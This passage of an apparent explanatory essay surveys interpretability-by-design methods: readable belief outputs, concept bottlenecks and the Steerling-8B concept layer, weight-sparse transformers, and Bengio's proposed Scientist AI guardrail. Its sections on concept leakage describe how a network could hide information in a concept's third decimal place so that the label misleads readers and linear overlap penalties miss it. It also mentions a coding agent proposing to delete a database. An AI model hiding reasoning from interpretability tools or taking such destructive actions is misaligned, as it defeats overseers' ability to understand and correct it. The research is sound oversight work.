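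So learning a readable belief improved performance here. But the network computes the belief and the action separately from the same internal features, and the policy doesn't use the reported belief. If a programmer changed it from 0.97 to 0.85, the action would stay the same. The output is in effect a probe trained along with the network. It is better evidence than an ordinary probe that the features contain the belief, but it isn't evidence of anything more.

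The method also needs a simulator that can calculate the correct belief. The tasks in the table had between 57 and 807 world states, far fewer than the billion that thirty yes-or-no facts produce.

### Forcing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes the named quantities part of the route from input to output. One part of the network predicts a set of concepts that people have labelled, and the next part sees only those predictions:

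input → concepts → output

An agent in the tiger problem might have two concepts, the probability that the tiger is on the left and the size of the penalty. If the policy received only these, changing the probability from 0.97 to 0.85 would have to affect its decision whenever the belief mattered.

But the labels may not describe everything that passes through. At a belief of 0.97, the best action is to open the door with one step left and to listen with two, and neither concept includes the number of steps. A network trained on reward could encode that number in the third decimal place, outputting 0.971 when one step is left and 0.972 when two are left, and the rest of the network could use that digit to choose. Both numbers are accurate as beliefs, so the concept would still pass a test, but someone reading the label would misunderstand why the agent listened.

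A concept can carry information that its label leaves out, which researchers call concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing the concept would affect the output exactly as predicted, so a causal test would succeed even though the label was incomplete.

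One remedy is to train the second part of the network on the correct concept labels instead of the first part's predictions. Those predictions then can't carry hidden information to the second part during training. But once the network is in use, nobody supplies the correct labels, so the second part has to use the first part's predictions.

### A language model with a concept layer

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the startup Guide Labs, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They first used AI to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. The layer sits between the transformer and its output, and replaces the transformer's final vector h with

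h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of the vectors for labelled concepts, û is a similar sum for concepts the model learned without labels, and ε is the rest of h. The output layer multiplies h̄ by a fixed matrix, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered each word's score. In the later version of the model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at once.

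By the researchers' measure, the two kinds of concept together account for 88% of the scores. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so the concepts with names a person can read account for less. Removing the remainder ε would have raised the total to 100%, but in a trial this reduced the model's ability so much that the researchers kept ε.

The table compares Steerling-8B with other models of similar size, using average scores on seven benchmarks.

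| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computing power in training, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the concept layer. For a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale, but they estimated this trend from only four levels of computing power. All the models in the table are far weaker than today's best.

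The layer explains only the last step of the computation. It can show that the concept "sports" made a word more likely, but not why the transformer activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. Most of the concepts are topics or styles rather than statements, so a concept for databases could be active whether the model believed a database was live or a test copy.

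Changing a named concept didn't always work either. After the first stage of training, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the concept's vector to the model's internal state. The training hadn't included such changes. The researchers then trained the model to respond to them, and the average score for how clearly the intended concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. So even when designers give a concept a name and a place in the network, they may have to train the network separately to respond when that concept is changed.

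They used correct labels to limit leakage, but used them less as training went on and not at all by the end of the second stage. They also penalised overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. This penalty measures only linear overlap, so it wouldn't detect a message hidden in the strength of a labelled concept, such as one in the third decimal place in the tiger example.

### Simpler connections instead of labels

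In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the computation itself simple enough to follow, without choosing concepts in advance. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

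They then looked for the smallest part of each network, called a circuit, that could perform a given task. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same prediction error. One circuit, with nine connections, chooses the right kind of quotation mark to close a piece of text. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

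Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model use too few brackets. Both the model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake. The explanation therefore supplied a counterfactual that nobody had built in, although it concerned a simple rule rather than a belief about an uncertain world.

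Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights can be interpreted across all of a model's text, not just on one task. They removed a weight, found where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

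| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparsity made a large difference in the two story models, which give the fairest comparison. But most of the non-zero weights in both sparse models still had no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

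Sparsity reduces capability far more than a concept layer does. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes a trade-off between capability and interpretability, although larger sparse models improve both.

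A sparse model might instead help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated the change across to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other kind. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

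### A model that predicts but does not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a system that would keep its beliefs as statements people can read. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it Scientist AI and describes a world model that produces theories that could explain the evidence, and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The theories consist of logical statements, in ordinary or formal language, connected by cause and effect. Some statements can be about things nobody has observed directly, so the system could give a probability for "this database is a test copy".

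Linking statements to their causes avoids both the billion-row table and the assumption that all facts are independent. If each of thirty yes-or-no statements has at most three direct causes, the model needs at most 30 × 2³ = 240 probabilities. Calculating an answer from them can still take a lot of computation. People would also have to trust that the statements mean what they appear to mean. If a neural network assigns the probabilities, people will be able to read them but may not be able to tell how the network reached them.

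*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the system could judge an action's risks without committing to a single theory. It also notes that the proposal doesn't define how much of the world the model should cover, and that the model might have to include people's social and mental lives. A coding agent's decisions often depend on this part of the world, because it has to work out what its user really wants.

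Scientist AI is designed not to act. Bengio suggests using it as a guardrail that checks the actions another AI proposes. It might then explain why deleting a database was too dangerous to allow, but the coding agent's reasons for proposing the deletion would still be somewhere in its own activations.
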